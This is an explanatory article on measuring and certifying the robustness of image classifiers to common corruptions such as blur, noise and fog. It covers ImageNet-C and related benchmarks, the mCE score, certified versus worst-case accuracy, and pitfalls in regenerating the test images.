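# Measuring and certifying the robustness of image classifiers to common corruptions

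## What corruption robustness means and what can be asked of a classifier

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "fire engine". Its corruption robustness is the extent to which its labels stay correct when images degrade in ordinary ways, such as through poor focus, sensor noise in low light, fog or heavy file compression. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the subject, defines common corruptions as visible distortions that shift images away from the network's training data.

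People cope with most of this easily, but networks often do not. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, took a photograph that a network correctly labelled as a Persian cat. Blurring it slightly changed the label to "toy poodle", and adding random noise to the original changed it to "chow-chow". Newer networks have the same weakness. In the experiments of *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), everyday degradations lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2, two large pre-trained vision networks, and defocus blur lowered it most.

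### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. An image from ImageNet, the larger standard collection with a thousand classes, has 268,203 values at a size of 299 × 299 pixels. Below, $x$ is this list (with values from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness), $y$ is the correct label and $f(x)$ is the label the classifier returns.

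The network computes a probability for every class and outputs the most probable class as its label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images labeled correctly, and top-1 error is the remaining share. Some researchers instead report top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable. Dodge and Karam explain that this is a fairer measure for photographs containing several objects, since the official label usually covers only the dominant one. Accuracy on unaltered test images is called clean accuracy.

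If an image $x$ becomes $x'$, the change is the list of differences $\delta = x' - x$, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by adding 0.1 to all 3,072 values produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. Adding 0.1 to just one value gives the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of 0.1.

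Neither number measures how much change a person would notice. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that two images look alike if they are close enough in norm, but they can also look alike when they are far apart. For example, a slightly rotated photograph looks much the same as the original, although nearly every pixel value may have changed.

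### Corruptions and semantic perturbations

A corruption can be written as a function $c(x, s)$ that takes a clean image $x$ and a severity $s$ and returns a degraded image. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) uses the same structure, in which the corruption type, the severity and the clean image together determine the corrupted image.

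Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, simulate defocus blur by replacing each pixel with the average of the pixels inside a disc around it. The disc is an image of the lens aperture, and it grows with the distance between the object and the plane of focus. The radius of the disc is the severity. At radius 0 the image is unchanged, so $c(x, 0) = x$. The standard benchmarks use five fixed severity levels, but in a real camera the radius can vary continuously.

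A related literature deals with semantic perturbations, which alter an image without altering what it shows (a car rotated by 10° is still a car). Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, write that these perturbations typically have a larger pixel norm than the attacks earlier defences were built for, and that a few parameters control the whole change. They add that some, such as rotation, require interpolation between pixels, which makes guarantees harder to prove. One of their CIFAR-10 tests combines a rotation with a brightness shift of up to 10% and arbitrary pixel changes of ℓ2 norm up to 0.05. By the arithmetic above, the brightness shift alone can have an ℓ2 norm about 110 times that limit.

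An image change with few parameters can still cause a classifier to make many errors. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, so two numbers described the entire change. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts on each CIFAR-10 image, stopping at the first that produced a wrong label, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. Their formal definition requires that a human viewer assign the same class to the image before and after the change, and no formula captures this condition. Someone has to decide how much fog still leaves a car recognisable, and every result over a range of severities depends on that decision.

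Corruption benchmarks and work on semantic attacks overlap only partly. Defocus blur belongs to both. Rotation is a semantic perturbation but is absent from ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark. Random pixel noise is in ImageNet-C but fits the semantic description badly, because the resulting image depends not only on the severity, a single number giving the standard deviation, but also on a separate random draw for each of the many thousands of pixel values. Trying a few hundred radii is nearly enough to find the most damaging blur for a photograph, whereas choosing every noise value freely would mean constructing adversarial pixel noise, which is a different problem.

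### Average, worst-case and certified accuracy

In a made-up example, an evaluator blurs a photograph of a fire engine with discs whose radius can range from 0 to 8 pixels. The evaluator tests radii 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the classifier returns "fire engine" each time. A colleague then searches the range in steps of a tenth of a pixel and finds that the classifier returns "tow truck" at radius 6.7. A proof guarantees the label "fire engine" for every radius from 0 to 3. Whether the classifier is robust on this photograph depends on whether one judges robustness by the four tested radii, the worst result in the finer search, or the range covered by the proof.

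**Average accuracy** is what corruption benchmarks measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $C$ is a collection of corruptions, each at a fixed severity, ideally weighted by how often they occur in the world. The measure is the average of the classifier's accuracy under each corruption. The classifier labels the fire engine correctly at all four radii that the evaluator tested.

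**Worst-case accuracy** over a range $S$ of severities counts an image only if the label is correct at every severity in the range:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(S) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,f(c(x,s)) = y \ \text{ for every } s \in S\,\big].$$

Over radii from 0 to 8 the fire engine now scores zero, because of the single failure at 6.7.

The search has to run separately for each image. Suppose each of ten photographs is misclassified at exactly one of ten severities, and no two at the same one. Accuracy is 90% at every severity, so the average and the minimum are both 90%. Worst-case accuracy as the formula defines it is 0%, because every photograph fails at some severity. Published "worst-case" figures are often the less strict kind, calculated from accuracies over a whole set of images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images together with text, reports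 the largest loss of accuracy across 133 corruption settings as its worst-case drop. This is a useful check on an average, but it doesn't search for the worst setting for each image.

A classifier that labels an image correctly at high severity may still mislabel it at a lower one. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, reports that aggregate error rises with severity for all 23 corruptions, but cautions that this need not hold for every image or model. Engstrom and colleagues found that the rotation angles at which ImageNet classifiers mislabel a given image do not form one continuous range, so a classifier can label a photograph correctly at 10° and 30° but mislabel it at 20°.

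They also measured how much the choice between average and worst case matters. A standard ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 76.0%. Its accuracy was 63.4% when each image was randomly rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to about a tenth of its size. When they instead tried a grid of 775 combinations from the same range on each image, and counted the image as misclassified if any combination caused an error, accuracy was 31.4%. This is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, since combinations between the grid points could cause further failures.

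**Certified accuracy** replaces the search with a proof. The certified radius of a prediction, in the wording of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), is the largest radius for which the prediction is provably invariant. The example there is a ball of pixel changes measured in ℓ2 norm. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, apply the same idea to the parameters of a corruption, so that a radius of 3 for the fire engine means "any blur up to 3" and has nothing to do with the pixel norm of the result. If $R(x_i)$ is the certified radius of the $i$-th of $n$ test images, then

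$$A_{\text{cert}}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ R(x_i) \ge r \,\}.$$

Certified accuracy needs the condition $f(x_i) = y_i$ because a stable prediction can be wrong. A program that returns "cat" for every input has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Li and colleagues state the condition explicitly. The formula in *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, has only "samples verified to be robust" in the numerator, and a reader who meets that phrase should check that it excludes stable but wrong predictions.

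*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes the robustness radius, which is how far the prediction actually holds, from a certificate, which gives a lower bound on that radius. For the fire engine, the robustness radius lies between 3, the certified radius, and 6.7, where the search found a failure.

| Blur radii in the range | Tested radii with the right label | Failure found by search | Label guaranteed |
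|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 of 1 | no | yes |
| 0 to 5 | 2 of 2 | no | no |
| 0 to 8 | 4 of 4 | yes | no |

Nobody has found or ruled out a failure in the range from 0 to 5. Hao and colleagues illustrate the same situation with snow on a road scene. Their example is certified at severities of 0.3 and 0.5, but at 1.0 the label may be wrong, even though the model passes on other images corrupted just as heavily.

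### Why certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack

An attack, in this setting, is any procedure for picking a severity from the permitted range in the hope of producing a wrong label. It may be a random draw, a grid search, or an adaptive attack that uses knowledge of the defence. Suppose an image counts towards certified accuracy at radius $r$. Then its clean label is correct, and the label is the same at every severity up to $r$. Whatever severity the attacker picks from that range, the label is still correct, so the image also counts towards accuracy under attack. Every image in the certified count is therefore in the attacked count as well, and on the same test images

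$$A_{\text{cert}}(r) \;\le\; A_{\text{worst}}([0,r]) \;\le\; A_{\text{attack}}([0,r]).$$

The second inequality holds because an attack may miss some failures, but every failure it finds is real. True worst-case accuracy lies between the left-hand and right-hand figures and is usually impossible to compute. Better proofs raise the left-hand figure, and better attacks lower the right-hand one.

Li and colleagues report lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of their defended ImageNet classifiers, using 500 test images. For Gaussian blur, certified accuracy (the lower bound) was 51.6% and accuracy under their adaptive attacks (the upper bound) was 52.6%, a difference of only five images. For rotations of up to 30°, the figures were 30.4% and 37.8%, a difference of 37 images. The attacks did not cause errors on these 37 images, but the proof did not certify them either, and one cannot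 tell from these numbers whether the attacks were too weak or the proof too conservative.

The ordering holds only when both figures refer to the same classifier, images and range. An ImageNet-C score covers other corruptions at other strengths, so a certified accuracy for Gaussian blur may be above or below it without contradiction. The guarantees of Li and colleagues are also statistical, with an allowed error probability of 0.1%. They come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and works from the frequencies of the labels. If certified accuracy is clearly above attacked accuracy in a like-for-like comparison, the likely cause is a mistake in the code or the proof.

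### From separate studies to a standard benchmark

Dodge and Karam described their 2016 study as the first large-scale evaluation of deep networks on natural images under different types and levels of distortion. They tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet images distorted by blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. At a noise standard deviation of 90, accuracy averaged less than 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality setting dropped below 10.

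Later that year Vasiljevic and colleagues looked at blur more closely. The top-5 accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network, fell from 90.9% on sharp images to 81.5% with a defocus disc of radius 4 and 61.0% with radius 8. After brief further training on a mixture of sharp and defocused images, the network reached 87.0% at radius 8, so the blurred images still contained much of the information needed to classify them. The same training slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur, from 83.3% to 80.7%, an early sign that robustness to one corruption need not carry over to another. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, Song and Cheung, 2017) examined motion blur, defocus blur, Gaussian noise and a combination of them.

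These results are hard to compare. Dodge and Karam blurred with a Gaussian filter and tested a fifth of the ImageNet validation images, while Vasiljevic and colleagues mostly used disc and motion kernels, at a fixed image scale they chose. A researcher with a new method could pick whichever distortions favored it. Hendrycks and Dietterich said they built ImageNet-C partly to prevent researchers from changing the criteria for success and cherry-picking results. They published it in 2019 with a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the ImageNet validation images, and anyone can download the finished files or regenerate them from the published code.

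## Choosing the corruptions and producing the test images

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply one extra corruption per group for validation, so researchers can tune a method on these four and keep the original 15 for the final test. In the table below, the causes come from their paper, and the methods come from the code in YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning library with an adapted copy of Hendrycks's corruption functions.

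| Group | Corruption | Cause it imitates | How the code produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | low light | adds a normally distributed random number to every pixel value |
| Noise | Shot noise | light arriving in discrete particles | draws each value from a Poisson distribution centred on the true brightness |
| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors | sets a random share of values to 0 or 1 |
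| Noise | Speckle noise (extra) | none given | adds random numbers that are larger where the image is brighter |
| Blur | Defocus blur | image out of focus | averages over a disc |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | frosted windows or panels | exchanges neighbouring pixels at random, with a slight blur before and after |
| Blur | Motion blur | fast-moving camera | averages along a line at a random angle |
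| Blur | Zoom blur | camera moving rapidly towards an object | averages progressively enlarged copies |
| Blur | Gaussian blur (extra) | none given | averages with weights that decrease with distance |
| Weather | Snow | snowfall | whitens the image and adds streaks made from random noise |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | overlays part of a picture of frost |
| Weather | Fog | fog | adds a random cloud texture |
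| Weather | Brightness | changing daylight | raises the brightness of every pixel by one amount |
| Weather | Spatter (extra) | rain or mud on the lens | overlays random drops or patches |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting and the object's colour | moves every value towards the image's mean |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | none given | stretches and shifts regions of the image |
| Digital | Pixelation | enlarging a low-resolution image | shrinks the image and enlarges it again |
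| Digital | JPEG | lossy compression | saves the image at a low quality setting |
| Digital | Saturate (extra) | photo editing | weakens or strengthens the colours |

Some of these corruptions are narrower than their names suggest. The brightness corruption only brightens and the contrast corruption only reduces contrast, so none of the 19 types imitates an underexposed photograph. Gaussian noise reproduces the grain of a low-light photograph but not its darkness. An evaluator who cares about night-time images needs an additional test.

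Each severity has its own constants in the code. For Gaussian noise on ImageNet-sized images, the constant is the standard deviation, which is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severities 1 to 5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For shot noise, it is the average number of photons that a fully bright pixel receives, which falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. At severity 5, a pixel value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, because the code cuts off anything above full brightness.

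Real fog or frost also varies at a given strength, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built in random variation where they could. For example, every image gets its own fog cloud. Defocus blur, zoom blur, pixelation, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression have no random element, so the same image, constants and software always give the same result.

### Defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation as algorithms

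Defocus blur is the disc average that Vasiljevic and colleagues used. Let $r$ be the radius in pixels and $N_r$ the number of grid positions $(u,v)$ with $u^2+v^2\le r^2$. The kernel is the table of weights

$$K_r(u,v)=\begin{cases}1/N_r & \text{if } u^2+v^2\le r^2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the value at row $i$ and column $j$ of the blurred image is

$$c(x,r)_{i,j}=\sum_{u,v}K_r(u,v)\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}.$$

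This weighted sum uses the same weights at every position, so it is a convolution. The code applies it to each colour separately. At radius 3 the disc covers 29 pixels, and at radius 10 it covers 317. The code also softens the edge of the disc with a narrow Gaussian filter, whose width is a second constant.

Zoom blur imitates what a sensor records while the camera approaches an object. Let $Z_z(x)$ be the result of cutting out the central $1/z$ of the image's width and height and enlarging it to full size. For magnifications $1=z_1<z_2<\dots<z_m$, the corrupted image is

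$$c(x)=\frac{1}{m+1}\Big(x+\sum_{k=1}^{m}Z_{z_k}(x)\Big).$$

The original image counts twice, once as $x$ and once as $Z_1(x)$. The centre hardly moves between copies, so it stays fairly sharp, and the blur increases towards the edges. On an ImageNet-C picture, a point 50 pixels from the centre becomes a streak about 5 pixels long at severity 1 and 15 pixels long at severity 5. The step between magnifications grows from 0.01 at severity 1 to 0.03 at severity 5, where neighbouring copies are about three pixels apart near the edge and may look more like several faint outlines than a smooth blur.

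Pixelation shrinks a picture of width $w$ to width $\lfloor qw \rfloor$, where $q$ is a factor below 1 and the brackets mean rounding down, and then enlarges it to the old size. With $q=0.5$, a 4 × 4 picture becomes a 2 × 2 picture and then a 4 × 4 one again:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.3&0.8&0.8\\0.1&0.3&0.6&0.6\\0.9&0.9&0.2&0.4\\0.5&0.5&0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.7\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.7&0.7\\0.2&0.2&0.7&0.7\\0.7&0.7&0.3&0.3\\0.7&0.7&0.3&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

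Each value in the middle grid is the average of a 2 × 2 block. For instance, the top-left value is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2. Enlarging the grid copies each value into all four positions of its block, so the original differences within the block are lost.

YAMLE has separate constants for images above 64 pixels, at 64 pixels, and at 32 pixels or below. The largest and smallest sizes correspond to ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, respectively. The zoom figures in this table are rounded. The pixelation grids come from applying the formula above to the factors, for images of 224 and 32 pixels.

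| Constant | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus radius in pixels, ImageNet-C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Defocus radius in pixels, CIFAR-10-C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Largest magnification in zoom blur, ImageNet-C | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Largest magnification in zoom blur, CIFAR-10-C | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Pixelation factor, ImageNet-C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
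| Width of the shrunken image, ImageNet-C | 134 | 112 | 89 | 67 | 56 |
| Pixelation factor, CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Width of the shrunken image, CIFAR-10-C | 30 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 20 |

The failure at radius 6.7 in the fire engine example would fall between severities 3 and 4, and an ImageNet-C score would miss it.

In CIFAR-10-C, the first three severities of "defocus blur" are really a small Gaussian blur. Their discs have a radius below 1, so each contains only its centre pixel, and averaging over one pixel changes nothing. The blur comes from the filter meant to soften the disc's edge, which spreads the centre pixel's weight over its neighbours. The filter's widths at these severities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which leave the centre pixel with about 84%, 62% and 45% of the total weight. Only severities 4 and 5 average over a larger disc, of 5 and 9 pixels respectively,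 so a defence designed for disc-shaped blur is tested on it at only those two levels.

Pixelation can produce at most 32 different versions of a 32-pixel image, because the reduced size is rounded down to a whole number of pixels. Any factor from 0.9375 to just under 0.96875, for example, shrinks the image to 30 pixels a side. This is the size used at severity 1, where the resizing merges two pairs of neighbouring columns and two pairs of neighbouring rows. The other 28 columns and 28 rows are left alone, so about 77% of the pixels (28² of 32²) are unchanged.

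### What a severity level measures

Severity 3 may not be "medium" for every corruption. To test this, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each severity level changes an image. They applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, and compared each result with its original.

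One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared pixel difference when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Lower values mean stronger corruption, and a drop of 10 decibels means the mean squared difference is ten times larger. At severity 3, Gaussian noise had a PSNR of 15.8 decibels and JPEG compression 26.7, so the mean squared difference was roughly twelve times larger for Gaussian noise at the same severity level.

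Becker and colleagues also used LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. Higher values mean a larger perceptual difference.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Defocus blur | 0.276 | 0.340 | 0.428 | 0.489 | 0.534 |
| Zoom blur | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.449 |
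| Pixelation | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| JPEG | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Saturate | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

By this measure, the mildest zoom blur changes an image more than the heaviest pixelation does. Zoom blur also barely gets stronger after severity 2, so its five levels are much the same test. For saturate and elastic transformation, a higher severity does not always change the image more, because of the constants used in the code. Severities 1 and 2 of saturate make the colours weaker, while severities 3 to 5 make them stronger. Severities 1 and 2 of elastic transformation distort the image on a large scale, while the higher levels mostly make small local ripples.

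Corruptions with the same name can differ in strength at the same severity level. ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality, has its own version of "Gaussian blur". Becker and colleagues found that severity 1 of that blur leaves the image unchanged, while severity 1 of the ImageNet-C version lowers the PSNR to 27.5 decibels. They use these measurements to describe how strong a corruption is and do not claim that they predict how hard it is for a network. The values would also differ somewhat on ImageNet photographs. Even so, an evaluator who publishes accuracy by severity should also give the constants that define each severity level.

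### Choosing an edition

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain 75 corrupted versions of each original image, for totals of 3.75 million and 750,000 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, between the other two in image size. Their other datasets are CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, and versions of ImageNet-C at 64 × 64 pixels and at the larger size that Inception networks expect.

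The small editions are popular because they are quick to run, but their results may not carry over to larger images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the preprint that preceded the 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) stated, without giving numbers, that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. The 2019 paper omits this warning where it introduces CIFAR-10-C. In an early version of the instructions published with the code, Hendrycks and Dietterich gave a softer warning that gains on CIFAR-10-C may be much less indicative of gains on ImageNet-C.

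Judging by the constants, one reason may be that some corruptions are far milder on the small images. The largest defocus disc is about the same in both editions, with a radius of roughly 4.5% of the image width. But at severity 5, pixelation reduces an ImageNet-C picture to a quarter of its width and a CIFAR-10-C picture only to about five eighths. As severity rises, JPEG quality falls from 25 to 7 in ImageNet-C and from 80 to 40 in CIFAR-10-C. Some such adjustment was unavoidable because a 32-pixel picture has little detail to spare. However, it makes "JPEG, severity 5" a quite different test in each edition, and a method that removes light compression artefacts could do well on CIFAR-10-C and badly on ImageNet-C.

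MNIST-C is smaller still, consisting of corrupted versions of MNIST's handwritten digits, which are greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. It uses 15 corruptions selected from 31 candidates, each at a severity that made models fail while people could still read the digit. Several, including shot noise, motion blur and fog, are modified from ImageNet-C. Others, such as superimposed zigzag lines, suit digits better than photographs. MNIST-C is useful for checking that a method works at all, but it contains no defocus blur, zoom blur or pixelation.

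An evaluator with enough computing power should use ImageNet-C for claims about photographs and treat CIFAR-10-C as a development set. If a method is too slow for large images, as many certified defences are, the evaluator should present its CIFAR-10-C results as results about small images.

### Test sets beyond ImageNet-C

The 15 corruptions have been public since 2018, and researchers can design training methods around them, deliberately or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions and to say so clearly if they do. This rule doesn't rule out training on alterations that merely resemble the test corruptions. For instance, training on randomly shifted images may help a network handle motion blur.

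ImageNet-C-bar addresses this problem. According to Becker and colleagues, it uses ten corruptions chosen to be perceptually dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, and it has a CIFAR-10 counterpart. The corruptions include artificial patterns such as sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves. Few cameras produce such patterns, so the set adds little realism, but it can be used to check whether a gain in robustness extends to corruptions unlike the familiar ones.

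*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) takes issue with the physics instead. ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture equally, as if everything in the scene were at the same distance. In a photograph taken from a moving car, nearby objects smear more than distant ones. A lens with a wide aperture keeps objects at one distance sharp and blurs those in front of and behind it. For a simple lens, the radius of the blur disc at pixel $(i,j)$ satisfies

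$$r_{i,j}\;\propto\;\left|\frac{1}{d_{i,j}}-\frac{1}{d_{\text{focus}}}\right|,$$

where $d_{i,j}$ is the distance to the object seen at that pixel and $d_{\text{focus}}$ is the distance at which the lens focuses. The uniform blur of ImageNet-C is the special case in which every $d_{i,j}$ is equal.

The 3D set has 20 corruptions based on scene geometry, and some of them do more than blur the image, for example by letting one object hide another. The method requires the distance from the camera at every pixel. ImageNet photographs don't include this information, so a neural network estimates it, and any error in the estimate carries over into the test image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, added an ImageNet version of the set in May 2022. It described the corruptions as more realistic and as a way to check whether existing models had overfitted to ImageNet-C.

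OpticsBench keeps the blur uniform across the image but replaces the disc-shaped kernel with kernels calculated from lens aberrations. An ideal lens that is out of focus spreads a point of light into a disc. Real lenses have further aberrations, such as coma, which turns the point into a comet-like smear, and astigmatism, which stretches it in one direction. OpticsBench can therefore show whether a classifier that is robust to disc-shaped blur is also robust to the blur of an imperfect lens.

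Becker and colleagues classify existing corruptions by cause and appearance, and add no new ones. They place the cause in the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing or compression of the image, or its transfer through the system. Faults with different causes can look alike. For example, a picture may be blurred because the lens was out of focus, the camera moved, or the camera's software smoothed it. These blurs vary differently across the image, and a network that handles one may fail on another.

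Their scheme has twelve groups, each pairing a main cause with a main visual effect, which makes gaps in ImageNet-C easy to see. Fog, snow and frost fall under the environment, noise and blur under the sensor and optics, and pixelation, JPEG, contrast and elastic transformation under processing. None of the 19 types falls into the groups for occlusion, image transfer faults, or effects that appear only over time in video, such as flicker. Becker and colleagues' own test set for object detectors fills part of this gap with 16 camera and system failures, including broken sensors and memory errors. Some of these caused abrupt failures that the usual benchmark corruptions do not represent well.

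Some assignments are debatable. Frosted glass blur counts as a fault of the sensor and optics, although the glass is usually a window in front of the camera. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they assign ambiguous cases by convention. The scheme is still a good checklist. Someone evaluating a roadside camera would start with fog, snow, spatter and motion blur, while someone evaluating a service that receives uploaded pictures would start with compression, pixelation and saturation. A high score on any of these sets may not predict performance on real degraded photographs.

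### Faults in stored and regenerated images

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. They point out that an image with Gaussian noise is therefore also slightly corrupted by JPEG compression. If $J$ stands for the compression, the classifier receives $J(c(x,s))$ and not $c(x,s)$. The difference is small, but JPEG discards fine detail, and pixel noise is mostly fine detail. A proof covering $c(x,s)$ also does not strictly cover the stored file. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because it comes as plain numerical arrays, one per corruption, with a separate file of labels, as shown by the file list in TorchUncertainty, a library for testing how reliable networks are.

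Generating the corruptions in memory would avoid the extra compression in ImageNet-C too, but Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that evaluators use the stored files, so that every classifier is tested on exactly the same images. The stored files are the better choice for comparisons with published scores. An evaluator who needs severities between the five levels has to generate new images and should report those results separately.

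Resizing images can change the test without anyone noticing. The standard ImageNet-C files are already 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of most ImageNet networks. Until May 2022, RobustBench enlarged them to 256 × 256 and cropped out the central 224 × 224, as is routine for ordinary ImageNet photographs. The crop removes about 23% of the picture's area, and the enlargement smooths noise and widens blur. RobustBench scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

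The order of the steps also matters. Blurring a 448-pixel photograph with a disc of radius 10 and then shrinking it to 224 pixels leaves a disc of radius 5, which falls between severities 2 and 3 instead of at severity 5. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, distributes its own regenerated ImageNet-C with fixed random choices. Its maintainers corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding in version 3.1.0 of the dataset, so a score on it should come with the version number.

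Regenerating the test images, even carefully, may not reproduce the original files. The random corruptions need the same random numbers in the same order, and the others depend on how each software release resizes, filters or compresses an image. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the exact releases that the original code requires, including Pillow 5.0.0 and scikit-image 0.13.1. These date from around 2018, and few current systems use them.

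Adaptations for newer software can introduce larger differences. The YAMLE code has a new version of motion blur, described in its opening comment and written to avoid a dependency on another library. The new function builds a kernel named "horizontal" but puts its weights in a vertical column, so after the random rotation of up to 45°, the image blurs in a direction closer to vertical than to horizontal. The frosted glass blur also differs, but the opening comment omits this change. The original loop handles one pixel at a time, so a pixel can move repeatedly, while the faster replacement moves all pixels at once. Two other functions don't run at 224 × 224 pixels. Fog requires an image width that is a power of two, and frost stops with an error for any image larger than 64 pixels.

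An evaluator can catch most of these faults with two checks. The download code in TorchUncertainty lists a checksum for each CIFAR-10-C file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if they do. The evaluator can compare checksums to confirm that the files are the originals. Regenerated images will have different checksums, so the evaluator can instead run one publicly available network on the original and regenerated images and compare its error for each corruption and severity. A large difference on motion blur alone, for example, would suggest that the motion blur function had changed.

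## Scoring a classifier on corrupted images

Running a classifier on ImageNet-C produces 76 error rates, one for the clean images and one for each of the 75 corrupted versions. Most researchers combine them into the mean corruption error (mCE), an average-case score that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with the dataset.

### Corruption error and mCE

An evaluator computes the score in four steps:

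1. Measure the classifier's top-1 error on the clean images.
2. Measure its top-1 error on each corruption at each of the five severities.
3. For each corruption, add the five errors and divide the total by a baseline classifier's total on the same images. The result is the corruption error (CE) for that corruption.
4. Average the corruption errors of the 15 corruptions.

The usual baseline is AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

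$$\text{CE}_c^f = 100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c^f .$$

The clean error from step 1 plays no part in these formulas, but the relative version below needs it.

AlexNet scores exactly 100 on every corruption, and a lower score is better. The mCE is therefore not a percentage of images and can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scores 104.4.

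Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by a baseline because some corruptions are harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of brightened ones. The table gives these averages for all 15 corruptions and the published 2019 results for ResNet-50, a widely used network with a clean error of 23.9%.

| Corruption | AlexNet's mean error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
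|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 89 |
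| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 111 |
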